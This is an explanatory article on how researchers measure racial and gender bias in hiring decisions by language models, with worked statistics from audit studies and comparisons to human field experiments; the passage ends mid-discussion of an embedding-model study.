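# Bias in hiring decisions by language models that were not told to discriminate

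## What is hiring bias without instruction?

Hiring bias without instruction occurs when a language model treats demographic groups differently although nobody asked it to. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Employers now use them to find and sort applicants and to decide whom to call. Researchers study the bias mostly through experiments in which they submit applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race, sex or age, and compare the model's answers.

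Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large experiment of this kind, using pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real American job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same schooling, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. One name came from a list of distinctively Black names, such as Jamal and Latoya, and the other from a list of distinctively White names, such as Brad and Emily. The model received each application separately, with an instruction to act as a hiring manager and "decide whether to advance this candidate to a callback (phone screen)". The prompt did not mention race.

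GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, the answer differed only because of the name. The applicant with the White name got a yes in 953 of these pairs, and the applicant with the Black name got one in 443. Applicants with White names therefore got 510 more yeses, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

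A single split pair is little evidence of bias between groups, because pairs split in both directions. The bias is the imbalance between the 953 pairs that split one way and the 443 that split the other. Its direction also varies between models. GPT-3.5-turbo was the oldest of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, mostly by smaller margins.

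### How a prompt turns a model into a recruiter

In this experiment, the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) had two parts. The first gave the model its role (hiring manager), its task and the answer format (a single "yes" or "no"). The second gave the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the applicant's profile as a list of labelled fields. The model had no memory of earlier applicants and no hiring policy beyond any it had learned in training.

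From this text, the model computes a probability for each word that could come next. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of word, to zero, so that the model always gave its most probable answer. The name is part of the text, so it affects the probabilities. When "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, a small shift caused by the name can change the answer. Such a shift is too small to change the answer when the profile is clearly strong or weak, which is presumably why so many pairs get the same answer.

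Developers train a language model in two stages. They first train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a job posting and a résumé, it might write another résumé. The second stage is post-training, which some papers call alignment. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and usually with rewards for preferred ones, until it does what users ask and follows chosen norms, including some about discrimination.

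Employers use post-trained models, but base models matter to researchers because comparing the two versions can show at which stage a bias entered. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared both versions of ten models in *Monocultural Biases*. They required every output to name one of two candidates in a fixed format, so that the base versions would also give usable answers.

### Where models enter hiring, and who decides

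Hiring usually proceeds through search, screening, ranking, interviews and a final choice, and a model can do some of the work at each step. In search, the model looks for people who have not yet applied. According to IBM, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which runs on OpenAI's GPT, writes job descriptions, finds candidates and contacts them. Bias in search would be hard to notice because people the tool passes over may never learn about the job.

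Screening is a yes-or-no decision on each applicant, as in the opening case. Ranking puts applicants in order or picks among them, as in the two-candidate choice that Bone and colleagues used. Every applicant can pass a screen, but in a ranking one applicant moves up only if another moves down. At the interview stage, a model can question an applicant or grade a transcript, and at the last step it can recommend or choose the person who gets the offer. Both of these experiments stop at the callback, so they provide only indirect evidence about who gets the job.

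Ninety percent of US employers use AI screening tools to sort and rank job seekers, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). For the United Kingdom, Bone and colleagues cite a 2025 report that puts the share of companies using AI for hiring at 62%. Both figures cover AI in general. Many screening tools use older kinds of machine learning, and Stanford HAI describes tools built on language models and agents as a newer development. The share of employers who screen with a language model must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower.

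A model may advise a recruiter, or it may reject or invite applicants with no person involved. The commercial system that Stanford HAI describes is advisory. It labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend" and sends the label to the employer, who makes the decision. The American and British figures do not separate these two uses, so we cannot tell from them what share of employers let a model reject people on its own. Bone and colleagues expect models to make more of these decisions with less human involvement, but they do not estimate how many more.

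Software's advice can also become the decision in practice. According to Stanford HAI, companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. If a recruiter handles the volume by opening only the files marked "recommend", the software has in effect rejected the other applicants.

### Four levels of instruction

Uninstructed bias is a difference in how a model treats demographic groups when its prompt only describes the job and asks for a decision. Instructed bias is a difference caused by a prompt that asks for unequal treatment, presses for it or hints at it. Either kind can favour any group. Prompts fall into four levels, each shown here with an invented example.

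| Level | What the prompt adds to the job and the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | "Decide whether to advance this candidate." |
| Hint in the context | A remark that suggests a preference but asks for nothing | "The team is young and goes climbing together at weekends." |
| Organisational pressure | A goal, complaint or incentive that rewards unequal treatment | "Management is unhappy that our last two hires went on maternity leave." |
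| Explicit demand | An order to treat groups differently | "Do not advance anyone over 50." |

Only the first level can reveal uninstructed bias. The other three concern how a model responds to someone else's preference, where the obvious remedies are for the employer to stop expressing it or for the model to refuse to follow it. An employer whose prompt is already carefully neutral has no similar way to correct a tendency in the model itself.

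The neutral prompt also provides the baseline for measuring the effects of other prompts. Suppose a model advances younger applicants three percentage points more often than older ones under a neutral prompt, and five points more often after the remark about climbing. The remark accounts for two of those five points, but someone who tested only the second prompt would attribute all five to it.

The border between no instruction and a hint is blurry. Even a plain posting names an employer, an occupation and a town, all of which can be associated with particular groups. A posting for a sales assistant in a women's clothing shop is not a request to prefer women, but a model may respond as if it were. A workable rule is to count a posting as neutral if it only describes the job. An instruction to ignore race or treat everyone fairly is meant to reduce unequal treatment, so it belongs with the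 remedies for bias and not on this scale.

### Treatment, impact and intent

American law recognises two forms of discrimination in hiring, and the research uses the law's terms for them. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a 2022 field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, mentions a 2019 case of each. Both cases came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law.

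Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. The EEOC alleged it against a retail chain after employees at two stores told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales positions.

Adverse impact means that a practice that looks neutral selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate. The EEOC alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had an adverse impact on women.

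An experiment with swapped names tests for disparate treatment by changing only the name, which signals group membership, and keeping the rest of the résumé the same. Adverse impact is measured by comparing groups' selection rates across a whole pool of applicants, who differ in many ways at once. A common guideline, the four-fifths rule, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's. A model could show no disparate treatment in the name test and still have an adverse impact. For example, it might give Jamal and Brad identical answers on identical résumés but mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common in some groups than in others.

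A model can be biased in hiring even when nobody told it to discriminate or wanted it to. If changing an applicant's name changes the model's answer, the name had an effect, whatever anyone intended. Kline and colleagues apply the same standard to human employers. They measure disparate treatment "however motivated", which they count as occurring when an applicant's perceived race or sex influences the employer's decision to contact them.

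The law also does not require an admission of intent to discriminate. Kline and colleagues cite two 1977 Supreme Court decisions. Under one, a court can infer a discriminatory motive from the difference in treatment itself. Under the other, a large statistical disparity can sometimes establish an initial case of intentional discrimination. A finding of adverse impact does not require proof of motive. How courts apply these rules to software, and whether they hold the employer or the vendor responsible, are separate questions.

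A more serious objection is that names carry information besides race. Distinctively Black and White names differ on average in the income and education of the parents who chose them, so a recruiter might be reacting to class. Kline and colleagues checked this by comparing first names within each group of the same race and sex. They could not reject the hypothesis that all the names in a group drew the same response, which suggests that employers inferred race and sex from the names and little else. This check needs to be repeated for language models, because their training data includes each name in many contexts and they may well respond to particular names in ways that human recruiters do not.

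### The human baseline

Whether a gap of two percentage points is large depends partly on how large the gap is when people make the same decisions. The standard evidence on people comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equivalent except for a sign of group membership. Most comparisons in the literature on language models are with two American experiments of this kind.

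For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They chose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, and dropped the names that people misread. They sent four résumés in response to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and put a Black name on one of each kind.

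Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. A White name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Better credentials did not close the gap, because a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

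Kline and colleagues ran a much larger study, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies between 2019 and 2021. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs eight applications in four pairs, each with one Black and one White name. They also varied sex, age and several other characteristics at random. They recorded whether the employer tried to reach the applicant within 30 days.

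Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified, with high confidence, 23 companies that discriminated. The largest measured gap among these was 9.5 points, at a firm in car sales and services. The average gap between men and women was almost zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 points lower than for younger applicants.

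Both experiments found disparate treatment, but only the earlier one found a contact rate for Black applicants below four-fifths of the White rate, the usual threshold for adverse impact. The Black contact rate was about 67% of the White rate in the earlier experiment and about 92% in the later one. Names alone can therefore produce a statistically significant difference that does not come near that threshold.

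Later papers disagree about what Kline and colleagues found. Bone and colleagues give the racial gap as 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6 after controls for employer and occupation. The paper by Kline and colleagues supports 2.1 as the average. The analysis in it that best matches Gao and colleagues' description has separate effects for company and job title, and the mean gap there is 1.96. Controlling for employer would be unlikely to shrink the gap much, because the two applications in each pair went to the same job at the same company.

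The number 1.6 appears in the article, but not as the headline result. It is the gap for one reference applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree, club or pronouns on the résumé. An appendix gives 1.64 as the average across companies under one statistical model of how their gaps are distributed. One estimate of how much companies vary, which is a standard deviation rather than a gap, is also 1.6. It is unclear which of these is the source of the figure in the later literature.

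Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the human gap, but if the human gap is 2.1 points, the two are practically the same.

Even equal gaps in percentage points need not mean equal prejudice, because employers in a field experiment often fail to respond for reasons unrelated to the applicant. A position may be filled before anyone reads the résumé, for example. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anybody. Of the 220 employers who did call someone, 111 favoured the White names and 46 the Black names. The overall gap of 3.2 percentage points is an average over all the advertisements, including the great majority where no name could have made a difference. A language model under test decides on every application it receives, so non-responses don't shrink its gap.

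## How is a difference in selection rates measured?

Researchers usually measure a difference in selection rates with a paired audit, which is a correspondence experiment with a language model in the employer's place. The auditor counts how often candidates from each group advance and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The same answers can look biased or unbiased depending on the measure and the test.

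### From job postings to pairs of answers

Gao and colleagues sampled 6,007 entry-level postings from a commercial database to match the mix of large companies in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. For each posting, they generated four applicant profiles with schools and former employers that suited the region and industry. They made two copies of each profile and drew at random a Black name for one and a White name for the other. They then dropped postings with missing fields, which left 6,006 postings and 24,024 pairs.

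The wording of the prompt is the same for every application, and the model never sees the two copies of an application together. A program looks for the first "yes" or "no" in the reply and discards replies that contain neither. Some auditors submit each application several times to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the answers repeatable.

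The auditor then compares the two answers within each pair. Pairing matters because applicants' qualifications usually affect the answers much more than their names do. In a side experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) accidentally assigned weaker applications to the Black names, which then appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

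### Four measures of one difference

Let *n* be the number of pairs and *a* the number in which both applicants advanced. Let *b* be the number in which only the White-named applicant advanced, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named one did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The White names got *a* + *b* yeses and the Black names *a* + *c*, so the pairs with two yeses cancel out of the callback gap:

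(*a* + *b*)/*n* − (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 0.0212

White names were therefore ahead by 2.12 percentage points.

The impact ratio divides one selection rate by the other, so calculating it requires both rates, not just the gap between them. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all applicants. With a gap of 2.12 percentage points around that average, the rates are about 92.1% for White names and 89.9% for Black names, which gives an impact ratio of 0.98.

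Some papers report the natural logarithm of such a ratio, the log discrimination ratio:

ln(selection rate of the group / selection rate of the reference group)

The log ratio of two groups' selection rates is zero when the rates are equal, positive when the group being compared is selected more often than the reference group, and negative when it is selected less often. Swapping the groups changes only the sign, which makes results easier to average across models. Raising *e* to the power of the log ratio and subtracting one converts it back into a percentage difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a log ratio of +0.119 for women relative to men. Since *e* to the power 0.119 is about 1.13, the paper describes women as selected 13% more often.

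The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, whichever applicant comes out ahead.

| Measure | Calculation | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Callback gap | White rate − Black rate | 2.12 points, White names ahead |
| Impact ratio | Black rate ÷ White rate | about 0.98 |
| Log discrimination ratio | ln(Black rate ÷ White rate) | about −0.02 |
| Pairwise flip rate | split pairs ÷ all pairs | 5.8% |

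A model can have a high flip rate without a large gap in selection rates. In the same audit, GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave split answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. Of these, 1,421 favoured the Black name and 1,382 favoured the other name. The resulting gap of 0.16 points in favour of Black names was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Could chance produce the gap?

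If race had no effect, a split pair would be equally likely to favour either name. About 698 of the 1,396 split pairs would then favour the White name, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that figure) of about 19. The actual count was 953, which is 255 higher, or more than 13 standard deviations above 698.

McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, is a formal version of this comparison. It ignores the pairs with matching answers and computes

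(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 effectively rules out chance.

The coin-toss comparison assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not quite, because four pairs share each posting. A model that reacts to names in one shop's posting may do so in all four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also used a bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their own set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so sharing postings does not explain the gap.

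An audit a hundredth of the size, with 240 pairs, would have been much less conclusive. About 14 pairs would have split, perhaps 10 to 4, and a fair coin gives a division at least that uneven 18% of the time. The formula above is also inaccurate with so few split pairs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when there are fewer than 25 split pairs.

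### Why the same gap can pass or fail the four-fifths rule

The callback gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, while the four-fifths rule uses their ratio. The same gap therefore looks more serious under the rule when a smaller share of applicants advances. The first row below approximates GPT-3.5-turbo's result, and the other two apply the same gap to invented rates.

| Share advanced overall | White rate | Black rate | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
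|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 92.06% | 89.94% | 0.98 | passes |
| 50% | 51.06% | 48.94% | 0.96 | passes |
| 5% | 6.06% | 3.94% | 0.65 | fails |

A gap of 2.12 points breaks the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's selection rate is below 10.6%, since a fifth of 10.6 is 2.12. GPT-3.5-turbo selected such a large share of candidates that its gap was unlikely to break the rule. A real employer with hundreds of applicants for one job would have to select a much smaller share, and nobody can tell from the 91% result whether the gap would then stay at two points, shrink or grow.

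The ratio is also different when calculated from rejections. In the first row, the model rejected about 10.1% of the Black names and 7.9% of the White ones, so it rejected Black names about 27% more often. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates.

The rule also ignores sample size. Yashwant and colleagues give the example of a shortlist that selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, an impact ratio of 0.67, which fails the rule. If each group has ten members, the difference is one person. If each has a thousand, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which analyses selection rates from the vendor pymetrics, therefore counts a disparity as adverse impact only if it is both large enough to matter and statistically significant.

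The same paper argues for checking each position separately when one vendor's software serves many employers. In the pooled pymetrics data, the software selected 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But pooled totals for men and women could match even if software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Separate checks would show this, but each covers fewer applicants, so chance affects its result more.

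### Yes/no decisions, scores and forced choices

All these figures depend on what the auditor asks the model to produce. A yes/no answer leaves the shortlist entirely to the model, as *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out, whereas a score lets the employer set the cutoff.

Yes/no answers give selection rates directly, but they can't reveal a difference between groups when the model selects everyone. Chen and Xiao (2026) had this problem in *Beyond the Name*, which tested nine models on 620 fictitious Australian résumés. The résumés differed only in a closing section, where community activities and interests hinted at the applicant's background. Most of the models shortlisted every applicant, so their selection rates were the same for every group.

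Scores can show smaller differences than selection rates can, since a model may rate one applicant 82 and another 80 and still advance both. To convert scores into selection rates, the auditor has to choose a cutoff, which affects the result.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers then calculated impact ratios from the same scores at three cutoffs, as if the district had advanced everyone who scored at least 3, at least 4, or 5.

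With a cutoff of 3, selection rates were nearly equal for men and women and across racial groups. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants had higher selection rates than Black and Hispanic applicants, and the rates for men and women were still nearly equal. With a cutoff of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher rates than White applicants, and women had higher rates than men. The estimates at the higher cutoffs were imprecise, so the reversal in the racial pattern may be due to chance.

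The near equality at the lowest cutoff is weak evidence about the model, because almost everyone passed. According to the paper, about 5% of applicants got a 2 and nobody got a 1. (The percentages it gives for the four ratings add up to 110, so the 5% is approximate.) Black applicants made up 45% of the pool. Even if every applicant who failed had been Black, about 89% of Black applicants would have passed, against 100% of the others, so their pass rate could not have fallen below four-fifths of the others' rate.

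Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that, because these ratios describe real applicants with their own qualifications, the differences could reflect the applicant pool rather than the model's response to race or sex. To separate the two, they ran a second experiment in which they changed applicants' names and pronouns.

Auditors sometimes use the median score to avoid choosing a cutoff. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides the lowest share by the highest. But this fixes the overall selection rate at about half, and at that rate a small gap between groups easily passes the four-fifths rule. A system that passes at the median could still fail if the employer interviewed only the top tenth of applicants.

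Forced choices need no cutoff, because the model must pick one candidate from each pair. Wang and colleagues used pairs of candidates who differed in both qualifications and demographic labels, then estimated the effect of each label with qualifications held constant. The odds that the model picks the first candidate are the first candidate's selection rate divided by the second's, so the logarithm of those odds is a log discrimination ratio.

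The resulting percentages can make the change in a candidate's chances sound larger than it is. If a woman and a man are otherwise evenly matched, a ratio of 1.13 means that the model picks the woman 53% of the time and the man 47%. Her chance rises only three points from an even split, but the model picks her 13% more often than the man because his chance falls by the same three points. If the model would otherwise pick the woman 90% of the time, the same shift in the odds raises her chance only to 91%.

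When a model must choose between two résumés, the way they are presented can also produce what looks like a preference for one candidate. *Can AI Judge You?* found that the order of the résumés clearly affected which one the model chose. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) does this and averages the two results, scoring a win as one, a tie as a half and a loss as zero.

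Swapping the résumés' positions does not help when the models have no preference but must choose. In Chen and Xiao's head-to-head comparisons, forcing a choice produced an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to applicants with Anglo cues, which would ordinarily suggest severe adverse impact. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they tended to prefer résumés with the closing section to copies without it. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

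They conclude that the forced choice created the disparity. That is right for a screener that can advance both candidates, but an employer with one vacancy has to break the tie, and whatever breaks it decides who gets the job. Allowing a model to decline to choose can even change the direction of a difference. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models selected White applicants for software engineering jobs more often than equally qualified Black applicants when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to choose.

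Vohra and Ravikiran compared the formats more directly by giving five models the same profiles as ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings of four candidates. They allowed ties, but mixed stronger and weaker profiles so that the candidates were not all identical. Each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, the gap in yes/no decisions was at most about half a percentage point, and the rankings showed no detectable difference. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the data could not rule out that the two effects were equal.

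Rankings can also hide a penalty that applies equally to every applicant. Yashwant and colleagues had an embedding model, which converts texts to numbers and measures their similarity, rank 100 applicants for each of five jobs. They then gave all 100 the same set of demographic cues, ranked them again, and counted how many entered or left the top ten. Their impact ratio was based on how many of the original top ten stayed there. If the cues lowered every applicant's score by the same amount, nobody's position would change and both measures would show no bias. Only the change in scores, which they also recorded, would show such a penalty. Measuring its effect on a shortlist requires ranking applicants from different groups together.

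### The noise floor

A model may answer the same application differently the second time. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent three identical requests to a model running on their own computer at a temperature of zero and got two different decisions. This happened because the computer processes requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences can change a close decision. Commercial services can vary much more. Claude Haiku, which they used through a service that did not let them set the temperature, gave the same score on only about 35% of repeated inputs.

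This variation, called the noise floor, has little effect on the callback gap in a large audit, because random changes favour each group about equally often and cancel out. But it raises the flip rate, because every random change creates a split pair. Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 split pairs may therefore be noise, although noise cannot easily explain why more than two-thirds of them favoured the White name.

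An auditor submits each application again, unchanged, to measure how often the model's answer varies by chance. If two identical copies get different answers as often as a Black-named and a White-named copy do, the rate of differing answers is no evidence that the name has an effect.

### Comparing six groups at once

This comparison is misleading when an audit has more than two groups. *AgentFairBench* tests each profile with six names, a man's and a woman's from each of three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). The model makes a yes/no decision and gives a score, and the auditor can subtract the lowest of the six scores from the highest. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared this spread with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

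Almost all of the difference came from arithmetic, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1, even though no die is better than another.

For normally distributed noise, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of six values is 2.53 standard deviations, and the expected difference between two values is 1.13. If an audit uses the difference between two runs as its noise floor, the gap across six groups will therefore be about 2.25 times that floor on average, even when the model has no bias.

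The same error affects yes/no decisions. Suppose that the model says yes to a given profile with probability π on every call, whatever the name. The chance of *k* yeses in a row is π^*k*, and the chance of *k* noes is (1 − π)^*k*. The probability that *k* answers are not all the same is therefore

1 − π^*k* − (1 − π)^*k*

For two answers, the chance of disagreement is 1 − π² − (1 − π)², or 2π(1 − π). If π is one half, six answers include both a yes and a no 97% of the time and two answers do so 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.94. If π is 0.1, the figures are 47% and 18%, and the ratio is 2.60. The ratio approaches 3 as π approaches 0.

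An auditor can correct this mismatch by dividing the ratio by 2.25 or by building the noise floor from groups of six as well. Morla and colleagues took the second approach, drawing six values at a time from the variation between their repeated calls, which avoids assuming a bell curve. The mistaken method put 32 of their 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style above the noise floor, and the corrected method put 10 above it.

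The corrected ratio becomes huge and unstable when a model gives almost the same answers every time, because the noise floor it is divided by is then close to zero. Most of the remaining ten cases were of this kind.

### Shuffling the names

A randomization test does not require a noise floor. If names make no difference, then the six scores for one profile could equally well have landed on the six names in any other order. The test compares the actual arrangement with many random ones:

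1. Average each group's scores over all the profiles, and subtract the lowest group average from the highest.
2. Shuffle the six group labels at random within each profile and calculate the same difference again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times (10,000 in *AgentFairBench*) and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If 49 of 10,000 shuffles of the group labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (49 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or about 0.005. Shuffling the labels only among versions of the same profile prevents differences in qualifications from being mistaken for differences between groups. With two groups and yes/no answers, the procedure amounts to tossing a coin for each pair in which one version got a yes and the other a no, which is the exact form of McNemar's test.

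The test has to use group averages. Shuffling the labels within a profile does not change its highest or lowest score, so a test based on the gap between those scores would give a p-value of 1 however biased the model was.

The spread and the randomization test can give conflicting results. If a model adds one point to every Black woman's score while random variation moves scores by five points, the spread within each profile will hardly grow, but over enough profiles Black women's average will be detectably higher. A model's scores might also vary widely between individual names without consistently favoring any group, in which case the spread would be wide but the test would detect no difference. Morla and colleagues found cases of both kinds.

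### What an audit is able to detect

An audit that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. One way to check is to run the audit on a program with a known bias. Morla and colleagues replaced the model with a small program that subtracted 25 points, on a 100-point scale, from the score of every applicant with a Black woman's name, and confirmed that their software reported the disparity. They also confirmed that it reported a disparity of exactly zero for a program that treated every name alike. These tests show that the calculations work, but a 25-point penalty is easy to detect, so they do not show that the audit could detect a 2-point penalty.

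Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of several sizes in their medical triage rankings, not in hiring decisions, and then measured them. They measured planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly different from zero. They measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, neither of which could be distinguished from zero.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Morla and colleagues estimated it by simulation, expressing the difference as a fraction of the random variation between calls. With 24 profiles and two calls per name, their hiring audit had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in one group's scores, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. With 12 profiles, the chances fell to 77% and 33%. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three calls each, which would give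 a 97% chance of detecting the smaller shift.

The confidence interval from a large paired audit gives a rough idea of the audit's power. The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo implies a standard error of about 0.16 points. By the usual rule of thumb, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which here is about 0.44 points.

An auditor can use an equivalence test to support a claim that no important difference exists. The auditor chooses the smallest difference that would matter and checks whether the data exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limit for rankings, 0.067 places, from an earlier study of how models allocate charitable aid. Their first hiring sample was too small to exclude a penalty of that size for Black names. After seeing this result, they added 600 more groups of four candidates and could then exclude any penalty larger than 0.052 places.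 Because they had not planned the larger sample from the start, this conclusion is somewhat weaker than it would otherwise be. In lending and triage, they could not exclude a penalty of 0.067 places.

A very large audit has so much statistical power that even a trivial difference can be significant. In the rankings by Yashwant and colleagues, one set of demographic cues raised scores by 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was statistically significant but well below 0.02, the threshold they had set for concern.

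### Many tests at once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference in selection rates. An auditor who tests fourteen unbiased models has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Auditors also test several groups, jobs and formats, so the number of tests grows quickly.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias, so the corrected threshold is 0.36%. Nine models had significantly favoured Black names, but the results for two of them, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are not significant after the correction. GPT-3.5-turbo's result is still significant by a wide margin.

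The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses more real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports as significant. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The last p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

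Vohra and Ravikiran applied this correction to 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and triage, and none was statistically significant afterward. The 0.047-point advantage for Black names in hiring would have been significant if it had been the only test.

The result also depends on which tests the auditor includes when correcting for multiple testing. Morla and colleagues had planned to include every test, but after noticing that some used overlapping data, they kept only one result for each combination of model, task and prompt style. Four of the remaining 34 tests were significant, all in hiring. The original plan would have produced six significant results, and a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the tests would have produced three.

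## Which groups do language models favour by race and gender?

Most of the models released since 2024 advance women slightly more often than men when the rest of the application is the same. Many also advance applicants with Black names slightly more often than those with White names. Some earlier tests found that models favoured White names, as human employers had in field experiments. Results for Black men are less consistent. Differences between men and women grow when a model has to choose between two applicants instead of judging each alone.

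### The early tests

In 2024, the news organisation Bloomberg tested whether the name on a résumé changed how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked it. Bloomberg used GPT-4 to write eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs: financial analyst, software engineer, HR specialist and retail manager. It gave each résumé a name typical of one of eight groups (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women), shuffled the order and asked the model to rank all eight. It repeated this about 1,000 times per job. An unbiased model would put each group first about 12.5% of the time.

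Bloomberg reported that GPT put Black women first for the software job 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most favoured group. The pattern varied by job. ZDNET, a technology news site, reported that GPT seldom put men first for the HR and retail jobs, fields that women have historically dominated.

Bloomberg did not publish significance tests. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, written for interviewing.io, a company that offers practice interviews to engineers, Lerner ran them on Bloomberg's published counts. GPT-3.5's choices differed significantly from chance for financial analysts and HR specialists, but not for software engineers or retail managers. GPT-4's choices did not differ significantly from chance for any of the four jobs.

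Bloomberg may have calculated the 36% gap for software engineers from the wrong base. If 11% is 36% below the top group's share, as Bloomberg describes it, the top group came first about 17% of the time, and chance would rarely produce such an uneven split in 1,000 rankings. But Lerner's p-value of 0.47 for GPT-3.5 fits better if the top group's share was about 15%, which is 36% more than 11%.

Lerner's null results are also weak evidence of equal treatment. With 1,000 rankings, each group's share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test would often miss a difference of two points. Lerner acknowledges that 10,000 rankings might have revealed a bias.

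Another experiment from 2024 produced a much more lopsided result. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening with three embedding models. They put the names of Black and White men and women on 554 résumés and measured each résumé's similarity to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés and tested whether some groups were over-represented.

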